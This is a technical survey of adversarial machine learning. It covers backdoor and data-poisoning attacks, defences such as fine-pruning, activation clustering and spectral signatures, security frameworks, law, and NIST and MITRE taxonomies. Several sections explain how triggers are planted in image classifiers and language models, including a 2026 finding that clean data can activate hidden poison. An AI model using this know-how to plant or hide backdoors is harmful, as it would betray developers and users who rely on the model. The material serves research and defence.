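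Testing the network on ordinary images cannot reveal such a backdoor. If none of the test images contains the trigger, the measured accuracy doesn't reflect how the network behaves on images that do. A backdoored network could give the same answers as a clean one on all 10,000 MNIST test digits, yet differ from it on every digit with a bright corner. To find the backdoor, the user would have to test the trigger itself without knowing what it is. A small digit image allows about 200,000 combinations of one pixel and one brightness level, and vastly more patterns of several pixels.

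The researchers then trained a network to detect American traffic signs and classify them as stop signs, speed-limit signs or warning signs. The triggers were pictures about the size of a sticky note, and the attacker wanted the network to classify stop signs with a trigger as speed-limit signs.

| Trigger | Accuracy, all ordinary signs | Accuracy, ordinary speed limits | Stop signs with trigger labelled as speed limits |
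|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

A user would probably have been satisfied with the overall accuracy, but accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell by up to 12 percentage points. A user who checked each class separately might have noticed a problem, though not its cause.

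Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. Their backdoored network classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. Stickers also fooled sign classifiers that had not been tampered with that same summer, but those stickers needed carefully calculated patterns. An attacker using a backdoor can choose almost any mark, but must have interfered with the training.

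### Retraining and downloaded models

In the second scenario, a user downloads a trained network and adapts it to a new task (transfer learning). The user often keeps the early layers, which detect general shapes, and retrains only the last few. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network trained on American traffic signs, kept its convolutional layers, and retrained the last three layers on ordinary Swedish signs.

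| Network before retraining | Accuracy, ordinary Swedish signs | Accuracy, signs with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored, strengthened 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| Backdoored, strengthened 100 times | 59.4% | 30.8% |

The backdoor survived in a weaker form. The user kept the layers containing the units that responded to the trigger, so those units still responded to it. But the retrained layers had learned only from ordinary signs, so the trigger lowered accuracy by about 13 points instead of fooling the network nearly every time. The attacker could strengthen the effect by multiplying the weights leading into the trigger-responsive units before releasing the network. The paper's summary gives an average drop in accuracy of 25%, but this figure comes from the version with those weights multiplied by 20, which was also less accurate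 on ordinary signs.

Gu and colleagues then checked how people obtained such networks. The most popular source was the Caffe Model Zoo, a public list of 39 models that anyone could edit. Many entries gave a hash, a short code computed from the model's file, so that users could check whether the file had changed, but 22 entries had none. One popular model's hash did not match its file, probably because the model's author had forgotten to update the hash, and none of the 24 comments on the model mentioned the mismatch.

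The researchers recommended digital signatures and trusted sources. These would stop someone from swapping a model on its way to the user but would not help if the publisher had planted the backdoor, since a signature shows only who released the file.

### A few added photographs

The attacker in *BadNets* controlled the whole training process. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) studied a much weaker attacker in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*. This attacker knew neither the model nor its training data and could only add a few images to it, as a dishonest employee on a data-collection team might. The target was a face-recognition network trained on about 600,000 images of 1,283 people.

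In the simplest attack, the attacker added to the training data five slightly noisy copies of one person's photograph, labelled as someone else. In all ten trials, the trained network then identified that photograph, and new noisy versions of it, as the other person. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs was between 97.50% and 97.85%, compared with 97.83% without the attack.

A pair of glasses made a more flexible trigger, because anyone could wear them. To hide the glasses from people checking the training images, the researchers blended them faintly into each face. For a pixel that the glasses cover, with k the glasses and x the original face, the new value is

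$$\alpha k+(1-\alpha)x$$

"Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning" (2017) blended glasses into training images at an opacity (α) of 0.2, so they were barely visible, and used full opacity (α = 1) to trigger the backdoor. With purple sunglasses, adding 57 of these images to the training data was enough for a success rate above 90%. With large black-framed glasses, 57 images gave a success rate of only 7.25%, perhaps because the frames cover less of the face. With 577 images, every pair tested worked more than 90% of the time.

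Fifty-seven images are about 0.01% of the training set, but they would make up roughly a tenth of the images under the target person's name, since each person had about 470 on average. Training also used the same number of images for each person in every round, so the rest of the collection did little to reduce the effect of the poisoned ones.

The attack was less reliable when five people wore real glasses in front of a camera, and Xinyun Chen and colleagues had to include real photographs among the poisoned images. Sunglasses worked every time for two of the five people after 40 added images, but sometimes failed for the other three even after 200.

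Simple defences failed. Counting the images for each person did not help, because the counts already varied widely. Discarding the 5% of images whose pixels differed most from the average removed none of the poisoned ones.

### Certified limits on poisoning

A few months earlier, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, had sought a limit on the damage that any poisoning attack could do. They studied the older aim of raising the overall error. In their model, the defender starts with n clean examples, and the attacker, who knows all of them, adds another εn. The defender discards every example outside an allowed region F, such as those too far from the centre of their class, and trains on the rest. For any parameters θ, the following quantity is an upper limit on the average training loss that the attacker can force:

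$$U(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{clean}}}\ell(\theta;x,y)\;+\;\varepsilon\max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(\theta;x,y)$$

The second term is for the case where the attacker puts every poisoned example at the worst point the filter allows. Training will find parameters at least as good as θ, so the defender looks for the θ with the smallest U. The worst points found during this search also form an actual attack, which shows how close the limit is to what an attacker can achieve.

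When the defender knew the true centre of each class, the method worked well on images. With poison equal to 30% of the clean data, no attack tested raised the error above 4% in telling the digit 1 from 7 or dogs from fish. The certified limits were 7% for the digits and 10% for the animals. But for film reviews represented with a vocabulary of almost 90,000 words, adding only 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%, because the many irrelevant words gave the attacker far more ways to get past the filter.

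A real defender has to estimate the true centres from data that may contain poison. In that case, 30% poison raised the error on the digits to 40%, because the poisoned examples moved the estimated centres and let worse examples through. At 5% or less, the digits were still safe.

The limits also depend on the model doing about as well on new data as on its training data, and on the filter removing little useful data. They do not cover neural networks, whose training may stop at a poor solution, or backdoors, which leave ordinary error almost unchanged. In 2018, *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* reported new attacks that defeated filtering defences of this kind.

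### Removing idle units

In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) proposed a defence for someone who has received a trained network and has some clean data to test it on. Two of them had worked on *BadNets*, where they noticed that some units became active only when the trigger was present. A defender can therefore run clean inputs through the network, remove the least active units one by one, and stop when accuracy starts to fall.

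They tested pruning on three backdoors, allowing accuracy to fall by up to 4%. It cut the trigger's success rate from 99% to 0% in face recognition, from 77% to 13% in speech recognition, and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

Pruning relies on different units handling ordinary and triggered inputs. Liu and colleagues then designed an attack that concentrated both tasks in the same units, so pruning no longer removed the backdoor. They countered this attack with fine-pruning, which prunes the network and then briefly retrains it on clean data. In the best cases, the trigger's success rate fell to zero and accuracy dropped by only 0.4 percentage points.

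Fine-pruning needs data the defender can trust. This requirement is reasonable for a company that outsources only its training, but less so for one that collects its data from strangers. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) raised this objection and also noted that fine-pruning makes the network less accurate.

### Sorting the training data by activations

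Bryant Chen's group wanted to find the poisoned examples without any trusted data. They reasoned that a network relies on different features when it labels a stop sign with a trigger as "speed limit" than when it labels a real speed-limit sign. They expected this difference to show up in the network's activations, the numbers its units produce.

The defender trains a network on the suspect data and records the last hidden layer's activations for each example. K-means, a standard clustering method, then uses these activations to divide the examples with each label into two clusters. It always produces two clusters, even when there is no poison, so the defender still has to decide whether one is suspicious. Clean data tended to split roughly in half, while poisoned data gave one small cluster and one large one. The defender can also train a new network without a suspect cluster and use it to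 classify that cluster. If the new network classifies most of the examples labeled "speed limit" as stop signs, they are probably poisoned.

The group tested this on digits, traffic signs and film reviews. The method put poisoned and clean examples in separate clusters more than 99% of the time. It assumes that the poison makes up less than half of a class and that the trigger strongly affects the activations. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), the clusters do not separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel in a CIFAR-10 image. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that a score for cluster separation could not distinguish clean sets of images from sets with triggers. But those triggers exploited weaknesses in normally trained networks, and the method was not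 designed to find such weaknesses.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also examined the network's inner layers but replaced clustering with a test from robust statistics, the study of estimates that hold up when some data are corrupt. Their method has six steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each class, record the values that a late layer gives for every training image. This list of values is the image's representation, R(x).
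3. Subtract the class average from each representation.
4. Find the direction v in which the results vary most.
5. Score each image by how far it lies from the average along that direction, and remove the images with the highest scores.
6. Train a new network from scratch on the remaining images.

If R̂ is the class average, the score of image x_i is

$$\tau_i=\big((R(x_i)-\hat R)\cdot v\big)^2$$

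Suppose a class has 90 clean images near 0 along v and ten poisoned images near 10. The average is 1, so the clean images score about 1 and the poisoned ones about 81. The poisoned images also cause much of the variation, so the direction of greatest variation tends to point towards them.

Tran and colleagues proved that this works if the two groups are far enough apart. Let μ_c and μ_p be the average representations of the clean and poisoned images, ε the poisoned share of the class, and σ² a limit on the variance within each group in any direction. It is enough that

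$$\lVert\mu_c-\mu_p\rVert^2\ge\frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

The averages must be about 7.7σ apart if 10% of the class is poisoned and about 24σ apart if 1% is, so the guarantee is harder to obtain when less of the class is poisoned.

The researchers tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. They added 250 or 500 images with a small coloured mark and a wrong label. The table gives some of the results. The trigger's success rate is the share of marked test images that the network assigned to the attacker's class.

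| Attacker's class | Poisoned images | Trigger's success before | Poisoned images left | Trigger's success after | Same images, honest network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Bird | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Dog | 250 | 89.8% | 7 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Dog | 500 | 94.3% | 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Horse | 250 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Horse | 500 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.2% | 0.8% |

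Accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 92% and 93% throughout. The method missed the most poisoned images where the backdoor was weakest, but the 57 it left were too few to plant the backdoor again. It also worked when the researchers merged cats and dogs into one varied class, "pets".

The same test failed when applied directly to the pixels. A one-pixel trigger barely changes an image, but the network learns to amplify that change because it predicts the label so well. This also helps explain why Xinyun Chen's group could not find their poisoned photographs by comparing pixels.

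The defender must guess the largest number of poisoned images a class might contain, and the method removes one and a half times that number from every class. With a guess of 250, it removes 375 images from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, or 3,750 in total, to find at most 250 poisoned ones in a single class. Removing that many did little harm on CIFAR-10 but might do more where data are scarce. Like activation clustering, the method requires the training data, so it cannot help someone who downloads only a finished network.

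Tran's group suggested that attackers would find it hard to avoid leaving a signature. A year later, *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) described an attack whose poisoned images have correct labels and do not show the trigger. In each test, 100 of the 800 images in the target class were poisoned, and the spectral method could flag 135. For most pairs of classes it found none of the poisoned images, because their representations were too similar to those of the clean images. In its best result it found almost half.

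Researchers were still adapting the spectral signature method in 2025, when *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* applied it to models that process program code. The attacks in that study worked every time, even when only 1% of the training data was poisoned.

### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Companies train language models on huge collections of text from sources they do not control, which may include poisoned documents. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Souly and colleagues, who reported that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, regardless of how much clean text the models were trained on.

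Clarke's group found that adding clean data can even make poisoned data effective. In one experiment, a model told to answer in German produced 5,000 lists of numbers for requests that mentioned a particular name. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists from requests without that name, the copy answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned the name, and never otherwise.

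They explain this as a problem of working out which feature matters. In the poisoned examples, the trigger always appears together with the task, in this case continuing a list of numbers. Training tends to link the hidden behaviour to the task, so it does not appear in ordinary conversation. The clean examples contain the same task without the behaviour, which leaves the trigger as the better explanation. In their simple statistical model, the share of the behaviour that the trigger produces is

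$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar the two kinds of task are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how hard it is to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively, during training. The researchers chose a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With these values and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. The formula does not explain why poisoned examples alone sometimes worked when there were enough of them.

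The effect also appeared in a small digit classifier much like the ones in *BadNets*. The researchers poisoned only images of the digits 0 to 4 and then tested the trigger on images of other digits. The trigger worked on 9.8% of those test images without the extra clean images and on 60.5% with the extra clean images.

In another experiment, the trigger was an instruction meant to make training safer. Developers sometimes add an instruction requesting bad behaviour to training examples that contain it, so that the model will not behave that way without the instruction. When Clarke and colleagues mixed such examples with clean ones, the model gave harmful answers 15.7% of the time under that instruction, compared with 6.7% after training on the bad examples alone. Under a normal instruction, the rate stayed close to that of the original model.

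All these experiments except the digit classifier used small language models and added the poison after the models' main training, so the effect may differ in the largest models. But a company could test a suspicious batch of data separately, find nothing wrong, and then create a backdoor by mixing the batch with good data. Clarke and colleagues suggest, but have not yet tested, removing features that reveal where each example came from, such as distinctive templates, before combining data from different sources.

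## The first frameworks for the security of learning systems

By 2018, researchers had published papers on evasion, poisoning, backdoors, model extraction and membership inference, each with its own assumptions about the attacker. A company that relied on a learned classifier still had to work out which of these attacks threatened its product, and how badly. It could use Barreno's three axes to name the attacks but not to measure them. Several groups tried to go further by writing new frameworks.

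### Describing the attacker, then testing

Designers normally estimate a classifier's accuracy on data they have held back. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, added a second test, on data that a simulated attacker has altered. The designer first describes the attacker:

1. The goal is the harm the attacker wants to do, and whether it concerns particular inputs or any input.
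2. The knowledge covers five things: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the trained parameters, and any answers the classifier gives to test inputs.
3. The capability is what the attacker can change: training data or only later inputs, how many examples of each class, and which features by how much.
4. The strategy is the attack that best achieves the goal within those limits.

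The designer then works out what the data would look like under this attack. If the attacker controls a share a of the examples in class y, the inputs in that class follow the distribution

$$p(x\mid y)=(1-a)\,p_0(x\mid y)+a\,p_{\text{attack}}(x\mid y)$$

where p₀ describes ordinary inputs. Suppose spammers use a new trick in 30% of their mail. Then a is 0.3 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail, so the designer leaves 70% of the spam in the test set alone and replaces the rest with simulated attack messages. The designer doesn't need a formula for p_attack, only a supply of simulated examples to draw from.

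Biggio and colleagues used the procedure to choose between eight spam filters, which combined two kinds of linear classifier with four vocabularies of 1,000 to 20,000 words. The filters performed almost equally well on ordinary mail. They then simulated a spammer who knew the filters' weights and could add or disguise words. Every filter let all the spam through after 30 to 50 changed words, but logistic regression with 20,000 words resisted the attack clearly better than the others at every step. A designer who tested the filters only on ordinary mail would have had no reason to prefer it.

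In their test of a network intrusion detector, the ranking of two settings reversed more sharply under attack. The detector was a support vector machine with an RBF kernel, trained on normal web traffic and retrained on recent traffic as it ran. An attacker could poison it with harmless packets that had the same number of each byte value as a real intrusion, for instance by shuffling the intrusion's bytes. Without an attack, the detector did slightly better with the kernel's parameter γ at 0.5 than at 0.01, but it did worse once about 1% of the training packets came from the attacker. With γ at 0.01, its performance hardly changed until the attacker's share passed 30%. With a high γ, the detector learns to accept a small region around every packet it was trained on, including the attacker's.

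The researchers acknowledged that such results depend on the data. Their guidelines for simulating attacks are also general, by their own account, so someone who knows spam or network traffic still has to decide what a real attacker could do.

### Accuracy against attack strength

Repeating the test with increasingly strong attacks gives what Biggio and Roli call a security evaluation curve. The table shows invented curves for two image classifiers. Attack strength is the most that any pixel may change, in brightness steps.

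| Largest change | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 94% |
| 2 | 93% | 93% |
| 4 | 78% | 91% |
| 8 | 55% | 86% |
| 16 | 20% | 70% |

Classifier A is more accurate without an attack, the two are equally accurate when attackers can change pixels by two steps, and B is far more accurate against larger changes. The better choice depends on how common attacks are. If a share p of inputs comes from attackers who can change pixels by eight steps, A's overall accuracy is 97 − 42p per cent and B's is 94 − 8p per cent. B is more accurate overall when p is above 3/34, or about 9 per cent. This calculation treats all errors alike, which suits a photo album better than a bank vault, where one successful intruder may do more harm than a thousand customers having to try again.

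A better attack can lower a curve that plots accuracy against the size of the attacker's change. Biggio and Roli write that such a curve ensures accuracy won't drop by more than a certain amount while the change stays within a certain limit, but that guarantee requires a certificate.

"Wild Patterns" also tidied the 2014 model. It writes the attacker's strategy as a single problem:

$$D^{*}\in\arg\max_{D'\in\Phi(D)}A(D',\theta)$$

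D is the set of examples the attacker starts from, Φ(D) is the set of permitted alterations of those examples, θ is what the attacker knows, and A measures how well an alteration serves the attacker's goal. In evasion, A can be the wrong class's score minus the right class's score. In poisoning, it can be the model's loss on clean data after training on the altered set. In this notation, attacks that had seemed unrelated differ only in A and Φ.

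The same paper disputes the idea of an attacker with no knowledge of the target. Someone who attacks a malware detector through queries alone must still know roughly what it examines. For example, adding code that never executes will not affect a detector that runs programs and monitors their behaviour. Likewise, anyone attacking a network that recognises animals knows that its designers trained it on pictures of animals.

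### From the sensor to the decision

The Cagliari framework covers a classifier and its data. *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues released in November 2016, covers the whole system around the classifier. A security conference published a revised version in 2018. The paper traces an input from the physical world through the system and back. For example, a car's camera photographs a traffic sign and stores the picture as a file, software turns the file into an array of numbers, the model turns the array into probabilities, and the car brakes or doesn't. An attacker can interfere at any of these points, or while the training data is being collected.

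In the published version, Papernot and colleagues ask the designer to list everyone involved and decide how far to trust each of them. They name four groups: the owners of the data, the suppliers of the system, its users, and outsiders who can reach it or influence its inputs. They then sort attacks by the three standard properties of computer security (confidentiality, integrity and availability) and add privacy. Confidentiality and privacy attacks use much the same methods but differ in who distrusts whom. For example, a company that sells predictions wants to keep its model confidential from customers, while a patient wants to keep medical records private from the company or its other customers.

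They also rank attackers by their power over training. The weakest can only read training data, which is enough to build a substitute model. Stronger attackers can add or alter examples, and the strongest can tamper with the learning algorithm. The dishonest employee Xinyun Chen describes, who slipped a few photographs into a face collection, is in the middle of this scale, and the supplier in *BadNets* is at the top.

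Availability fits the scheme less easily. Papernot and colleagues say it is ill defined for a model alone but makes sense for the system that uses the model. If a false reading makes a driverless car stop, the model has made an error, and the owner has a car that is out of service. They conclude that securing the model is necessary but not sufficient for securing its surroundings.

The 2016 version promised a "no free lunch" theorem about the trade-off between accuracy and resistance to attack when training data are limited. The published version has no such theorem, but calls for a better understanding of how sensitive models are to their training data and to the inputs they classify.

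### Ten principles from 1975

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published a list of design principles for secure computer systems in 1975. In 2017, *On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems* used the list to assess two methods of private training. Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, applied all ten principles to learning systems in general.

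| Principle | Meaning | Example in machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe defaults | Refuse unless there is a reason to allow | Withhold predictions made with low confidence |
| Open design | Don't depend on a secret design | Attackers get around hidden gradients with a substitute model |
| Separation of privilege | Require two keys | Train on users' own devices and collect only the model updates |
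| Work factor | Compare an attack's cost with the attacker's means | A puzzle only people can solve fails if people solve it cheaply |
| Psychological acceptability | Make protection easy to use correctly | A vote among teachers is easier to explain than noisy gradients |
| Economy of mechanism | Keep it small and simple | Careful adversarial training beats many elaborate defences |
| Complete mediation | Check every access | Control who can query the model, and check where data come from |
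| Least privilege | Give each part only the access it needs | Cut the system off from its training data after training |
| Least common mechanism | Share as little as possible between users | Send untrusted queries to a sturdier, slower model |
| Compromise recording | Log the break-ins you can't prevent | Keep records of suspicious queries |

The principles work as a checklist, but some of the suggested measures are weak. For a system that keeps learning, Papernot proposes training a candidate model on each new batch of data and discarding the batch if performance on trusted examples changes too much. This forces an attacker to poison the system gradually, which the Boiling Frog attack had already done to a traffic detector. A confidence threshold has a similar weakness, since an attacker can adjust an input until the network's confidence exceeds the threshold.

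Papernot's discussion of the work factor is more original. He observes that whoever moves second has the advantage. An owner can watermark a model by training it to give an unusual answer to a secret trigger, which makes stolen copies recognisable later. The watermark is technically a backdoor, but the owner has to commit to it first and the thief can then try to remove it, whereas with a hostile backdoor the attacker commits first and the defender tries to remove it. Papernot thinks removal is usually the easier job, which favours the defender against backdoors and the thief against watermarks.

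Papernot hoped that machine learning might escape the usual arms race because so much of it is mathematics. Cryptography made rapid progress once its researchers had defined exactly what an attacker may do and what counts as winning. Differential privacy gives machine learning such a definition for privacy, but nobody had found an equivalent for security. The nearest candidate, a limit on pixel changes, makes sense only for images. Bo Li of the University of Illinois, who spoke on a workshop panel with Papernot, estimated that adaptive attacks could defeat perhaps 90% of existing defences, according to the National Academies' account of the panel, *Security Risks of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems*.

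### A face-recognition door lock

Suppose an office installs a lock that opens when a camera recognises an employee. A software company trained the face-recognition network, and the lock updates its stored pictures from recent visits to keep up as people age or grow beards.

A designer who follows the framework of Biggio and colleagues begins by describing an attacker. For a face-recognition lock, this might be an outsider who wants to get in by impersonating a particular employee. The outsider has photographs of the employee from the internet, doesn't know the network's parameters, and can show the camera anything from a printed photograph to patterned glasses. The designer simulates these attacks and plots how often the lock opens as the disguise covers more of the face. In a second scenario, an accomplice on the staff alters the stored pictures a little at each visit.

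The framework is most useful when intuition misleads. The designer of a face-recognition system might add a fingerprint reader, expecting that an intruder would then have to fake both. Biggio and colleagues tested this idea on match scores from 517 people. They set a combined face-and-fingerprint system to accept 90% of genuine users and 0.1% of impostors. With a perfect copy of the face alone, an impostor got in 10% of the time, and with a perfect copy of the fingerprint alone, about 70%. The system adds the evidence from both, so an excellent match on one can outweigh a poor match on the other. The researchers acknowledged that perfect copies are a pessimistic assumption.

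This analysis covers only the network and its data. Papernot and colleagues, who use workplace face recognition as their own example of a trust model, would have the designer examine the whole system, from the camera to the lock. Someone could unplug the camera and feed in a recording, or send the "open" command directly to the lock. The software company might have planted a backdoor. If it also hosts the network, employees may worry about what it does with their pictures, and model inversion might recover a recognisable face. An attacker who only wants to cause disruption could make the lock reject everyone until the staff wedge the door open.

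This gives the designer a long list of concerns but no numbers to rank them by. The list also omits a burglar who copies the stored pictures from an unprotected server, because Papernot and colleagues treat access to the computer that holds the model and the data as a traditional problem outside their scope. Saltzer and Schroeder's principles cover that case, since complete mediation applies to servers as much as to models. Applying the principles also raises a safety question, because a lock that stays shut when in doubt protects against burglars but is dangerous in a fire.

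### Two meanings of "targeted"

The frameworks share most of their vocabulary, but "targeted" means different things in different papers. For Barreno's group, an attack is targeted if it concerns particular inputs or victims. In most papers on adversarial images, it is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong label. The door lock shows that these are separate choices:

| | Any employee's name will do | Only the director's name will do |
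|---|---|---|
| One particular intruder | A dismissed worker wants to get in as anybody | A dismissed worker wants to get into the director's office |
| Anyone at all | A vandal wants the lock to confuse everybody | A backdoor admits whoever wears certain glasses as the director |

Barreno's group called an attack "targeted" if it was aimed at particular inputs, but papers on adversarial images use the word for an attack that aims for a particular wrong label. Papernot and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by calling the latter "source-target misclassification". Biggio and Roli keep the older meaning of "targeted" and call an attack "error-specific" if it needs one particular wrong label and "error-generic" if any will do. In a footnote, they complain about a paper that had used "targeted" and "indiscriminate" for this distinction between labels. Their terms are clearer, but most researchers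 working on images went on saying "targeted".

### Government reports and misuse

The US government addressed the subject in October 2016, in two documents from the White House's National Science and Technology Council. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* advised agencies to consider how AI and cybersecurity affect each other, and to consult security specialists about making AI systems resilient to intelligent adversaries. The accompanying research plan named adversarial machine learning as a key area and mentioned contaminated training data, modified algorithms and disguises that fool face recognition. The documents set out topics for research and consultation but gave companies nothing to test their systems against.

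In February 2018, 26 researchers from universities, civil-society organisations and OpenAI published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Most earlier work on the security of machine learning had studied attacks on models, but this report was mainly about people who use a working model to harm others. It covered digital attacks such as automated phishing, physical ones such as weaponised drones, and political ones such as surveillance and fake video. It predicted that AI would make existing attacks cheaper and new ones possible. It also discussed adversarial examples as a way to make someone else's AI system fail, and recommended practices from computer security, such as hiring people to attack one's own systems and reporting flaws privately before publishing them.

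The older frameworks don't fit the wider subject well. In the Cagliari model, the attacker tries to make a classifier err, reveal something or become useless, but a criminal who uses a language model to write convincing phishing messages wants it to work properly.

### What the law covered

Later in 2018, Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues examined how American law would apply to the attacks in the research literature in *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*. Judges had hardly dealt with the question, so the paper's answers are informed guesses.

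Their main candidate is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1980s anti-hacking law that forbids accessing or damaging computers without authorisation. Someone who swaps a pretrained model while a user downloads it has plainly violated the Act. A prosecutor would have to stretch the law to cover other attacks, for example by arguing that a doctored picture of a cheque or a sticker on a stop sign is "code" that someone transmitted to a computer and that damaged it. The Act is even harder to apply to poisoning when a system is meant to learn from strangers. With a chatbot like Tay, it's unclear when harmless messages become malicious or when the system counts as damaged.

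Copyright protects the text of a program, not what it does, so a model copied by the methods of Tramèr's group would probably not infringe. Reconstructed training data may also be unprotected if they consist of facts, though pictures and sound recordings have more protection. Trade-secret law might help an owner who took reasonable precautions. Terms of service can forbid copying, but they bind only the customer, not a third party who later obtains the model. These limits weaken BigML's assurance that the law would deter thieves.

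Siva Kumar and colleagues consider who is liable when an attack on a product injures someone. In their example, the maker of a camera drone takes a model from a public collection, converts it to different software and runs it on a rented cloud service. An adversarial example then makes the drone crash into someone. A court would ask whether the maker had been careless and would look for an industry standard of reasonable care, but none existed.

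### What the first frameworks left out

Much of what the early frameworks neglected was ordinary computer security. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite work by Qixue Xiao and others, who in 2017 made a system misclassify images by exploiting a memory error in OpenCV, a widely used image-processing library. The attack needs no gradient, and adversarial training would not stop it. In a 2018 paper, Papernot says that a model can only be as secure as the computer it runs on and mentions insiders who leak models and chips that leak data, but he treats these as background to the attacks on learning itself.

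Nobody had an established procedure for responding to an attack on a learning system. Siva Kumar and colleagues asked for systems that raise an alarm when under attack and keep useful logs, and for written response and recovery plans. To rank threats, they suggested borrowing DREAD, a scheme for software that scores a threat by its potential damage, how reliably it works, how easy it is to exploit, how many users it affects and how easily an attacker would discover it. The logs would be hard to interpret because, as Papernot had pointed out, nobody knew how to distinguish the queries of someone copying a model from those of a legitimate customer.

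The frameworks also had little evidence about real attackers. Biggio and Roli cited Microsoft's chatbot Tay and an accusation against the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab as evidence that poisoning was a practical threat. Kaspersky had allegedly planted harmless files marked as malware on VirusTotal so that rival products would learn to block them. Kaspersky denied it, and the public evidence on Tay is ambiguous.

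Almost nothing was published on whether companies used any of this work. When Siva Kumar and others at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations for a paper published in 2020, 25 of them said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), which reports a security evaluation of a deployed system built on deep networks, found problems that neither of Papernot's surveys had discussed. It also confirmed an argument by Gilmer's group that harmful inputs include much more than adversarial examples.

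### The successors at NIST and MITRE

In March 2025, the US standards agency NIST published a new edition of its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, which is similar to the framework in the 2014 paper. It sorts attacks by the stage of learning they affect and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For classifiers and similar models, the goals are still to damage availability, integrity or privacy. The taxonomy also keeps the older sense of "targeted" for poisoning, where a targeted attack changes the model's answers on a few chosen inputs.

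Most of what is new is in the part on generative models. It adds a fourth attacker goal, misuse, which means getting around a model's restrictions so that it will help with something harmful. The attacker model now includes the concern of the 2018 report on malicious use. The same part also covers instructions hidden in a web page or document that a language model reads for someone, which have no close counterpart in the early frameworks. The taxonomy describes attacks, defences and their known limits, but it has no equivalent of the security evaluation curve, so a company that has classified its threats still has to find its own way to measure them.

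MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, took a different approach with ATLAS, which it started in 2020 with Microsoft and other companies. ATLAS has the same format as MITRE's catalogue of ordinary hacking techniques. It describes an attack step by step, from gathering information about the target, through gaining access, to stealing data or doing damage. Fooling the model may be only one of the steps. ATLAS also includes case studies from researchers' tests and real incidents, which provide some of the evidence the first frameworks lacked.

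In one of its cases, which resembles the door lock, two people in China got past the face check on a government tax system. They used phones altered to bypass the camera and fed the system video made from photographs they had bought. They then issued fraudulent invoices worth about $77 million. The network may have worked as designed, since the intruders had replaced the camera feed. In Papernot's pipeline, this attack falls between the sensor and the model, but a curve of accuracy against pixel changes would not have revealed the vulnerability.

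### "AI security" in 2026

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues write in *AI Security Priorities*, a July 2026 agenda for the field, that early work on AI security assumed narrow models that did one bounded job inside a larger system. They now use the term more broadly, for everything between AI and cybersecurity, including the protection of model files, the use of AI by hackers and defenders, and the control of AI agents that might themselves turn malicious.

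More than 20 specialists contributed to the agenda, and 14 of them scored possible projects at a workshop. They ranked a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems as most important. Sharing information about incidents came second. Two more of the top ten projects concern model theft. Hardware that shields a model while it runs came fourth, and tamper-proof modules to hold its parameters came eighth. Papernot and colleagues had left model theft to others in 2018, when a stolen classifier was worth far less than a leading language model is now. Plans for responding to incidents, which Siva Kumar's group had also asked for in 2018, came third on a separate list of the most cost-effective projects. A standard set of terms came ninth on that list, 20 years after Barreno's taxonomy.

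The ranking reflects the views of a small group, and some of the people behind it have a stake in the outcome. Three of them work for Irregular, which sells security tests to AI laboratories, and another helped found a company that makes tools for monitoring AI agents. Gekker and colleagues disclose this at length and had independent reviewers check for bias. They also cite a World Economic Forum survey in which only 37% of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before using them.

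Another project worth the effort is to model the threat from an AI system that attacks the computers it runs on. In every framework from 2014 to 2018, the attacker was a person, and the model was either the target or, in the report on malicious use, the weapon. A designer could still describe such a system's knowledge and capability, which depend partly on what access the designer gives it. The system's goal is harder to fit into the 2014 method, which starts from an attacker whose goal the designer can state in advance.
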